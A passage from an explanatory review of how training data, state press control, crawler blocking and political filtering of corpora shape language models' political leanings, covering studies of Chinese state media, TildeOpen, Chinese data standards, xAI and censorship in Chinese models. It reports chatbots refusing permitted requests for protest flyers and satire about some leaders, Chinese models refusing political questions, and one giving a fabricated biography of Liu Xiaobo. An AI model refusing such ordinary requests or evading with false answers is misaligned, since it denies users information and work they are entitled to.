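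The lean also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training data did not cover. Most of the change on those questions came as the Democratic share rose from 30 to 70 per cent, so a developer could get most of the effect without removing one side entirely.

### What later training does to a lean

Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model and every later version leaned in the same political direction. Post-training probably strengthened the lean. The fine-tuning conversations expressed significantly stronger positions than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. But Olmo 3 was the only model family for which the team had data from every training stage.

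In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well five base models and their post-trained versions predicted politicians' texts. Across ten languages, both versions usually predicted social democrats' manifestos best and nationalists' worst. On speeches by eight groupings in the European Parliament, each base model's perplexity scores correlated with those of its post-trained version at 0.97 to 0.99.

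A model can predict a text well without agreeing with it. In the European Parliament, the models predicted the large centre-left and centre-right groups best, which suggests that familiarity with mainstream political language matters more here than a preference for the left. The study is good evidence that much of what a model learned about political language survives post-training, but weaker evidence about the opinions an assistant will express.

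Those opinions can change quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions during post-training on two public sets of conversations. On immigration, one set raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The other set raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Later preference training usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. It could change the model's positions when the researchers made the two answers differ in values.

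Whether later training can remove a political lean depends on the method. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of one model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from zero to 99 per cent. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version to an even split. DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started. To reach an even split with DPO, strongly partisan versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers. With some methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of data balanced certain versions.

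A lean that later training had reversed could return. When the researchers scaled down the changes from the final stage, models that had first leaned Republican and then Democratic switched 59 per cent of their Democratic answers, compared with 1 per cent for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how easily someone could undo their lean.

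Partisan leans also passed to other models. The team had the partisan models answer sets of 5,000 questions on subjects such as school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the lean, including those from different model families, where the preference for owls had failed to transfer. A model trained on another model's answers could therefore acquire its political lean even if none of the questions were about politics.

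The subject of later training also affects whether a model keeps its earlier values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a model that acquired compassion towards animals during mid-training. Training it to be generally helpful eroded that compassion, while training it to write code preserved it. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, can also have leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that they keep value differences from the base models they were built from, although enough preference data can narrow the gap. Neither study concerned partisan politics.

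Some developers try to counter partisan leanings. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes training Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and engagement. Even so, *Uncovering political bias in large language models* found that leading models were consistently left-leaning or centrist. It compared their positions with real votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, which avoids judging everything by American parties. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a commercial model's lean comes from the corpus and how much from later training, because they lack the datasets and intermediate versions that made the comparison possible for Olmo 3.

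## How does state control of the press reach models whose developers never sought it?

A government that controls its country's press also shapes much of what web crawlers collect there, and developers elsewhere train their models on that text. Nobody at an AI company has to favour that government or know what its newspapers print. The fullest evidence is in *State media control influences large language models*, which Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. In six linked studies, they traced Chinese state text into an open training corpus, looked for signs of it in commercial chatbots, and tested whether other countries fit the same pattern.

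### State text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or curates. One contained 530,694 articles that commercial and party newspapers ran on orders from China's central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader. The team compared both with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl.

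To find copied text, they broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how much their sequences matched. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two texts of about 100 words each would reach that score if they shared one 24-word passage. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other 95 per cent.

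About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. When the team ran the same comparison with articles from Chinese Wikipedia, only 0.13 per cent matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent matched state text, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A source that is minor in the whole corpus can be a major one on a single subject. But most of the matched documents shared only some passages with a state article, so the state's share of the words is lower than these percentages.

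A developer who wanted to exclude this text would have to search for its wording, because a blocklist of state websites would remove little of it. Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think the main reason is that standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, with or without an order to print them. Deleting duplicates would not remove the text either, since the makers of CulturaX had already done that.

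The 1.64 per cent figure also understates the state's influence. It excludes most ordinary reporting by state outlets such as the news agency Xinhua, and a search for matching text cannot find articles that censors deleted.

### Traces in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team looked for memorised text. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and measured how closely the continuation resembled the real ending. The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. They reproduced common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, such as copyright disclaimers, at no higher a rate.

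The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so these rates do not mean that the models had memorised up to a tenth of China's state media. A model could also learn a popular slogan without training on a scripted article. The researchers therefore also tested randomly selected three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and found that the models could reproduce some of these too. The test is good evidence that state text was in the training data, but it cannot measure how much there was or what weight the companies gave it.

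### What scripted news does to a model

To measure the effect of such text, the team gave further pretraining to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
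- a random sample of CulturaX documents of similar length, leaving out any that matched state-coordinated media.

Every version then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. All three sets of documents made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news described it as a democracy.

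Both kinds of news came from state-controlled media and covered similar topics in the same years, so the subject matter cannot explain why the scripted articles had more effect. One possible reason is that scripts repeat the same claims in the same words. This would fit Krestnikov's experiments, in which models readily learned wrong answers that followed a consistent rule.

However, the 80 per cent measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. If training had made every answer slightly more favourable, the figure would have been 100 per cent. The state text also had more influence in the experiment than it would have in a commercial model, because it came late in training with no other text mixed in. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they do not know how closely the experiment imitates commercial training.

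The effect also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in Chinese and carried over to other languages, including English, but most to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. This variation let the researchers test commercial models without seeing their training data.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media influences a commercial model, the model's answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) gives an example from the research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

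In a preregistered experiment, Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants read each pair of answers in a single language, without knowing which answer had come from the Chinese prompt, and chose the more favourable one. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for questions about other subjects, the latter no different from guessing.

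The team then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The larger or newer model from each company showed the gap more strongly:

| Model | Answers about China that were more favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Several models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. This fits the explanation, because Chinese state media presumably treat the two pairs of countries differently too.

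The pattern held for questions that real people had asked, including 822 about Xi or the Communist Party that Chinese-speaking users had put to ChatGPT. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, mostly school essays and texts for work, and 30 per cent were for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who never used a chatbot, through essays and reports that one wrote for somebody else.

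### Thirty-seven other countries

The last of the six studies tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, including Hungary, Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. Much of the text in such a language about the country's politics is likely to come from that country's press. The researchers gave four commercial models 4,941 prompts about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

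The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, so these languages do not simply make a model more positive about everything. Results were similar with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and with Chinese for every model except Claude Sonnet.

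Other kinds of text may influence models in the same way as propaganda. In a smaller study of childhood vaccination schedules, the team found strong signs that public health institutions influence what models say in their country's language. The team expects an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

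### Rival explanations

Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the press best explains the six studies together, though they do not consider any single study decisive. They address some alternative explanations better than others.

Translation is probably not the cause. The team had to translate one answer in every pair to hide which prompt it came from, and translation could have made that answer sound warmer or colder. But the judges saw some pairs in Chinese and others in English, so the translated answer sometimes came from the Chinese prompt and sometimes from the English one. If translated text seemed more favourable, the effect would largely cancel out.

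Culture is harder to rule out. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write in English, for reasons unrelated to scripts. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, which could reflect sincere opinion, censorship of the opposite opinion, or state influence that the matching missed. Scripted news had an additional effect, so scripts can matter, but this does not show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from them. The gap could also arise because chatbots tailor answers to the likely reader, or because developers put more effort into post-training in English. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, so the 37-country result remains a correlation.

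No one has trained two large commercial models that differ only in whether their training data includes text shaped by state control of the press. That comparison would settle whether such text affects the models, but the researchers consider it prohibitively expensive, and it would be difficult to define a Chinese internet without the state's influence.

The models in the main studies are also old. The human raters judged answers from November 2023, and the 37-country audit dates from early 2025. The team therefore repeated the memorisation test, the two-language audit and the 37-country audit with the newest models at the time of publication. The results are on the project site for *State media control influences large language models*. Developers could remove the gap between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers it. An audit that compares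 languages would then no longer detect the state text still in the training data.

### Chatbots that decline to criticise

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study led by Nic Suzor, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver. They asked ten commercial models in English to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict it. According to ABC News, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping.

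The requests came from an Australian internet address and went to models hosted mainly in the United States. For the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the team chose the five restrictive countries because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities. None of those laws applied to the imagined user in Australia.

The Oversight Board's results are weak evidence about training data, because it tested only the models' outputs and could not determine what caused them. Its report lists latent biases in the data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Post-training is at least as likely a cause as the data, because developers commonly teach models to refuse requests at that stage. When models advised against protesting, they often cited legal risk and safety rather than praising the government. They were also more likely to advise supporting a government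 that permits criticism than one that restricts it, which would be surprising if they had absorbed a restrictive government's view of itself.

The models' explanations for refusing do not settle whether the difference comes from the corpus either. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump or King Charles. Running the same prompts on base models, which have not been trained to refuse, would be a better test.

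### Independent broadcasters leave the crawl

While Waight and colleagues traced one government's words, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, for pages from state media around the world. Their paper, *The World as Viewed by 136Countries*, identifies these outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They found 118 million pages in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing pages that appeared in more than one crawl.

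In this study, "state media" includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so Li and colleagues divided the outlets into independent and controlled ones. In 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages. By mid-2025 they supplied 93 per cent. That is a dramatic change, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages over the same period, after a peak of about 0.6 per cent in early 2017. Multiplying the shares together gives a better idea of what happened:

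| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets barely increased their share of the English web crawl. Independent public broadcasters almost disappeared from it.

The change came in two main steps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In the later step, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which is why Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers blocking crawlers. They say this step began in late 2024, but in their figures for individual crawls, the controlled share rises from about 70 per cent in late 2023 to about 80 per cent by May 2024. The earlier timing fits their explanation even better, since OpenAI had announced in August 2023 that site owners could use robots.txt to block its crawler.

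Page counts alone cannot prove that blocking was the cause, because Common Crawl also changes which pages it visits, but other evidence supports that explanation. The BBC, whose pages count as independent, was among the outlets that blocked every AI bot in Tobitt's analysis. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most visited websites and found that 58 per cent of politically neutral news outlets barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. Sites with audiences on the far left or far right were less likely to block crawlers than moderate ones. In training datasets, the share of moderate sources had fallen relative to hyperpartisan material.

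A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has reason to put up a paywall or block crawlers, because it loses something if a chatbot can repeat its reporting for free. A government-funded outlet that wants as many readers as possible has much less reason to do so. ABC News reports that Waight and colleagues found no evidence of governments intentionally trying to influence chatbots. A government would not need to try, as long as it kept its outlets freely available while other publishers withdrew their content.

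These figures also depend on which year's grades are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The change matters because the United States has more English state-media pages than any other country, and 58 per cent of them now count as controlled. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share rises nearly as much, from 33 to 82 per cent instead of from 39 to 93.

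"Controlled" is also a judgement about the outlet, not each article, so the 93 per cent does not measure propaganda. The group includes Al Jazeera and every South African and Singaporean state outlet in the dataset. One sample page from a controlled outlet is about English football, and another announces an Afrobeats album.

### Small languages

State media is a much larger part of the web in some languages that have few pages overall. Li and colleagues calculated its share of each language's pages in FineWeb2:

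| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share does not in itself indicate state control. For Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, the whole share comes from independent public broadcasters, and without them models would have even less to learn from. For Uyghur, the outlets outside the controlled group are unlabelled, so controlled outlets supply at least 10 per cent of Uyghur pages. Those outlets are not necessarily Chinese, because the controlled group now also includes Radio Free Asia, which belongs to the US Agency for Global Media.

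The whole Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, so the state-media share is roughly 30,000 pages. With so little text, one newsroom could noticeably change the balance within a few years, far more than it could in English. Uyghur speakers may also have few other sources to check a chatbot against.

The figure for Chinese looks surprisingly low next to the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora, but the gap is probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues traced state text wherever it appeared and found most of it elsewhere. In languages where official phrases spread as widely as in Chinese, counting pages on state websites could miss most of the state's text.

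State media can also reach a model after training, when the model searches for documents before it answers, so removing state media from the training corpus does not prevent the problem. Li and colleagues tested this with four older models and questions about 251 disputed territories. Searching Wikipedia nearly always moved the models' English answers closer to Wikipedia's account of who holds a territory. Searching state media moved the answers closer to that account in only 2 of 16 settings and further from it in 8.

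### An untouched crawl is not a neutral baseline

Censors and publishers influence what a model learns even if its developer tries to avoid political choices by training on everything a crawler collects, in its natural proportions. Even without any blocking, some countries' state outlets can supply far more text than others. FineWeb's English crawls contain 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets and about 160,000 from Ukrainian ones. In the English articles that Li and colleagues studied in detail, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the statements on most topics related to Crimea. One such statement said Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed it. No developer chose this imbalance. Private newspapers also cover Crimea, so these percentages don't describe everything a model would read on the subject.

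The earlier example of 100 documents about a leader, 40 of them favourable, shows the combined effect of censorship and blocking. If a censor deletes half of the independent papers' criticism, the favourable share rises to 55.6 per cent, just as it did when the developer dropped those articles. If half of the 52 remaining independent articles, critical and favourable alike, are also on sites that block crawlers, the crawler collects 26 of them and all 20 wire stories. Of these 46 documents, 28 are favourable, or 60.9 per cent.

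Even if a developer trained on all 46 documents with equal weight, the model would still learn from mostly favourable coverage. An inspector who compared the corpus with the candidate pool would find no difference, because the censor and the publishers had acted before the pool existed.

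## Who has selected training data on political grounds?

Few developers say publicly that politics influenced what they left out of a corpus. The best-documented case is that of a Latvian company that removed Russian web text about war, history and other contested subjects. In China, official rules make political content a reason to reject a whole source, and state bodies supply approved text. Elon Musk announced a more ambitious plan for his company xAI, but much less is known about what it did afterwards.

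### TildeOpen and the Russian web

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages, partly with European Union funding. Tilde wanted it to handle languages such as Latvian and Estonian better than models trained mostly on English do. The company took most of the text from public web collections and applied two filters with a political element.

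The first filter was a blocklist of web addresses, which the team applied to every language. Besides spam and pornography, it covered sites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a large group of sites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The second filter applied only to Russian, because the team still found strongly anti-Western text and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what the blocklist had left. The team sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. The removed clusters held about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

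Russian text made up 77.5 billion tokens, a little under 4 per cent of the training text. If the removed documents were of average length, the topic filter cut about 4 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the whole corpus. But those documents probably included most of the Russian text about the war in Ukraine.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filters partly by the scale of Russian propaganda. They cite research finding that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models. They also cite an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The audit is weak evidence that the chatbots learned these claims in training, because they can also find the network's articles by searching the web.

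Their argument about suppressed dissent is stronger. Since March 2022, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and a December 2022 law made it dangerous to disagree with the state on LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects therefore tends to repeat the official view, and a model trained on it would learn a consensus that may not exist. Waight and colleagues documented the same problem in Chinese. Bergmanis and colleagues believe that no developer had tried this kind of filtering before.

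The last reason is legal. The EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and Tilde treats blocking them as an obligation rather than an editorial choice. This explains only the blocklist, because the sanctions apply to outlets rather than subjects. The team itself chose to drop four subjects from the Russian text.

The main objection to the topic filter is that it also removes Russian text that contradicts the state. Latent Dirichlet allocation groups documents by vocabulary, and an exiled newspaper's report on the shelling of a Ukrainian city shares many words with an army press release. Such a filter could easily remove war coverage by Meduza, an independent Russian-language news site that journalists set up in Riga to escape censorship. Bergmanis and colleagues partly concede this point, acknowledging that strict filtering may lose social and cultural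 nuances found in places such as forums.

An invented example shows what a topic filter does to the balance of opinion. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 Russian documents about the war, of which 900 support the official line, and 1,000 documents in other languages, of which 100 do. A developer could drop 95 per cent of the Russian documents on the subject, or only 95 per cent of the supportive ones:

| Filter on the Russian text | Support for the official line in Russian | Support in all languages |
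|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 50% (1,000 of 2,000) |
| Drops 95% of all documents on the war | 90% (45 of 50) | 13.8% (145 of 1,050) |
| Drops 95% of supportive documents only | 31% (45 of 145) | 12.7% (145 of 1,145) |

Both filters have almost the same effect on the corpus as a whole, but the topic filter leaves the balance within Russian unchanged and removes 95 of the 100 dissenting documents. A model might then answer a question in Russian using the little official text that remains, or rely on what it learned in other languages. The second filter would keep the dissenting documents, but it would require Tilde to judge documents by their opinions, which is harder to do accurately and harder to defend.

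The team did not apply the topic filter to the other languages in its corpus, arguing that they come from countries where people can express a range of views on these subjects. That is doubtful for Turkish, which supplied 35.6 billion tokens, and for Hungarian, because Hungary has restricted the depiction of homosexuality to minors since 2021, though both countries are much less restrictive than Russia.

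Tilde disclosed the filter's method, its four themes, the share of documents removed and the reasons for removing them, which is much more than most developers reveal about any filter, but it did not measure the filter's effect. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much, and Bergmanis and colleagues say they did no systematic review of political bias because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Tilde could still have run a modest test, such as asking TildeOpen and a similar European model the same questions about Ukraine in Russian and in Latvian. That would not have isolated the filter's effect, but it could have shown whether an obvious problem remained.

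### What Chinese law requires of training data

Of the cases here, China regulates training data most directly, though its best-known regulation is fairly vague about politics. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, require developers to use data from lawful sources and to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". They explicitly mention the selection of training data only in a clause on preventing discrimination.

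The political requirements apply to the service as a whole, which must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. A developer could try to satisfy these rules by filtering the corpus, training the model to refuse, or blocking answers before users see them.

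A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, gives developers much more specific instructions. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must repeat the check after collection and must not train on any source that fails.

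"Illegal and unhealthy" refers to 29 risks, many of them ordinary, such as pornography, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. But the list begins with content that violates socialist core values. This includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, anything that harms the "national image", and anything that undermines social stability. An assessor could apply the last two descriptions to much political journalism.

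The 5 per cent rule can remove far more text than it targets. In the earlier example, independent papers supplied 80 of 100 documents about a leader, and 56 of the 80 were critical. Suppose the papers count as one source and an assessor decides that six of the critical articles harm the national image. That is 7.5 per cent of the source, so the developer has to drop all 80 articles. The favourable share then rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

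The standard allows a source to be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source training dataset, so a foreign newspaper might fail the test as a domain but pass unnoticed as a tiny part of a large, mostly non-political web collection. To cover such cases, developers must also filter all training data with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The recommended keyword library has at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and the developer updates it at least once a week.

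The standard also requires developers that need foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and it counts data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. It sets no percentage. An inspector can approve a corpus with no foreign data, so the rule limits foreign text but does not require any.

The 5 per cent threshold was already in an October 2023 draft, according to Geopolitechs's *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. That draft led to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that also handled the national standard. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the 2024 document defined prohibited content partly by referring to a separate regulation on online information, while the draft national standard relied only on its own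 list of risks.

Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the final version of the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The prefix GB/T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the government's filing and assessment process, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Its translators at CSET doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter demands while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

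Little public evidence shows what companies have dropped from their training data. The clearest example is in a regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for crawling the web. The report does not name the sources or explain why they were questionable, so the problem could have been copyright or privacy. It mentions politically sensitive content only in connection with filters at other companies.

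Chinese inspectors may know much more than outsiders about training data. The interim measures require developers to explain the sources and types of this data on request. Under the standard, inspectors review at least a tenth of the records of source checks, including what the developer did with sources that failed. Those records would show some of what is missing from a corpus, which outsiders can almost never see. But their purpose is to prove that the developer censored enough, and the public has no access to them. When CSET translated the draft of the companion standard on pretraining data, it could not find a public copy of the final version.

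### Officially approved text

The Chinese state also influences training data by supplying it. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* reports that a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association announced the release of a "Chinese Basic AI Corpus" on 20 December 2023. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* apparently describes the same corpus, which developers could download from the internet regulator's website after registering.

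Fifty billion tokens is too little to train a large model. If developers added the collection once to a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining run, it would make up less than 1 per cent of the text. Like the state news agency in the earlier example, it could still supply much of the training text about one subject, such as the Communist Party, depending on which topics it covers and how often developers repeat it.

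In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (李, 2024), an article about building a Chinese AI corpus, Li Dong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' library argues that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus. He wants the state to make building a Chinese corpus a national strategy, keep its content in the correct political direction, and share it openly with the world to increase China's influence over international opinion. This is one librarian's proposal, but the state has already acted on part of it. The New York Times' *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* reports that China has given developers free access to several large datasets, some of which carry official narratives.

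State media have also become involved in building models. By mid-2024, eleven major Chinese outlets had set up studios for AI-generated content or were collaborating on such content and on language models, according to China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than 250,000 rules about Chinese values for use in alignment. Developers would use these rules to specify how a model should behave, which is a different method from selecting its training text.

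The most openly political model came from a research institute under China's internet regulator. Zhuang, in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*, reported that the institute was testing the model internally and had not released it to the public. Zhuang describes the model as based largely on Xi's doctrine, while AP's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* lists the doctrine as one of seven databases, the other six mostly about information technology. Both could be true, because the number of databases does not show how much text each contains or how often the model trained on it.

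The institute disclosed the political source of the training data, so people who know the model's purpose should not mistake it for a neutral one. The public has no access to the model, so outsiders cannot compare its answers with those of ordinary Chinese models, which may follow the Party line nearly as closely on subjects that matter to the Party.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote on X that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. He also asked users to post "divisive facts" for training, which he defined as claims that were politically incorrect but true.

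Deleting errors is a form of omission, and its political effect depends on who decides what an error is. Musk published no criteria for identifying errors. The rest of the plan goes beyond selection, because a model would replace human-written text with its own. An inspector would need access to both the original and the new text to compare them.

The next month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed changes to the software and instructions around the chatbot rather than the underlying model. Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through its instructions, but that the base model had been trained on too much garbage. He said xAI would be far more selective about the data for its next base model instead of training on the whole internet. This is an unusually clear statement from the head of an AI company that he wanted to change a model's politics through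 its training data.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok and the closest public product to the rewritten corpus Musk described. None of this shows that xAI carried out the plan, or how much of any later Grok model's behaviour comes from selected data. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned models on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, but they measured the effect of such text on other companies' open models, not on Grok. A change in Grok could equally come from its instructions, which xAI can rewrite in minutes.

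### Does Chinese censorship come from the data or from later training?

The Chinese rules cover the corpus, later training and the finished service, so a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square could come from any of the three. Researchers have tried to narrow down the cause by comparing models, languages and stages of training.

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

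The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the refusals came only from training on a censored Chinese web, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. The difference between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability cannot explain it. Pan and Xu conclude that companies probably restrict their models to comply with the government, although they stress that the study does not establish cause.

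The comparison between languages is good evidence against the explanation that the Chinese web alone made the models refuse, but much weaker evidence against deliberate selection of data. The Chinese standard requires developers to filter training data in every language. If a company removed articles about dissidents from its Chinese and English text, its model would give little information about them in either language. The result would be a small gap between languages and a large one between models from different countries, as Pan and Xu found.

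The type of failure gives a better clue. A model that lacks information about a dissident would probably guess or make something up. Developers usually teach models to refuse politely in post-training, and ChatGLM's reply that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information is a refusal of this kind. Most of the difference in refusals therefore probably arose after pretraining, though a filter on the company's servers could also produce some of it.

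False answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This resembles the fluent nonsense about medicine that Rathi and Radford's filtered models produced, but it could also be a clumsy evasion or an ordinary mistake by an early model. Pan and Xu found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses and 8 per cent of ChatGLM's were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models they scored. Among the Chinese models whose figures they highlight, only DeepSeek is clearly above that range.

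Another hint is that ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was the only one based on a version released before the interim measures took effect in August 2023. But it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference just as well.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

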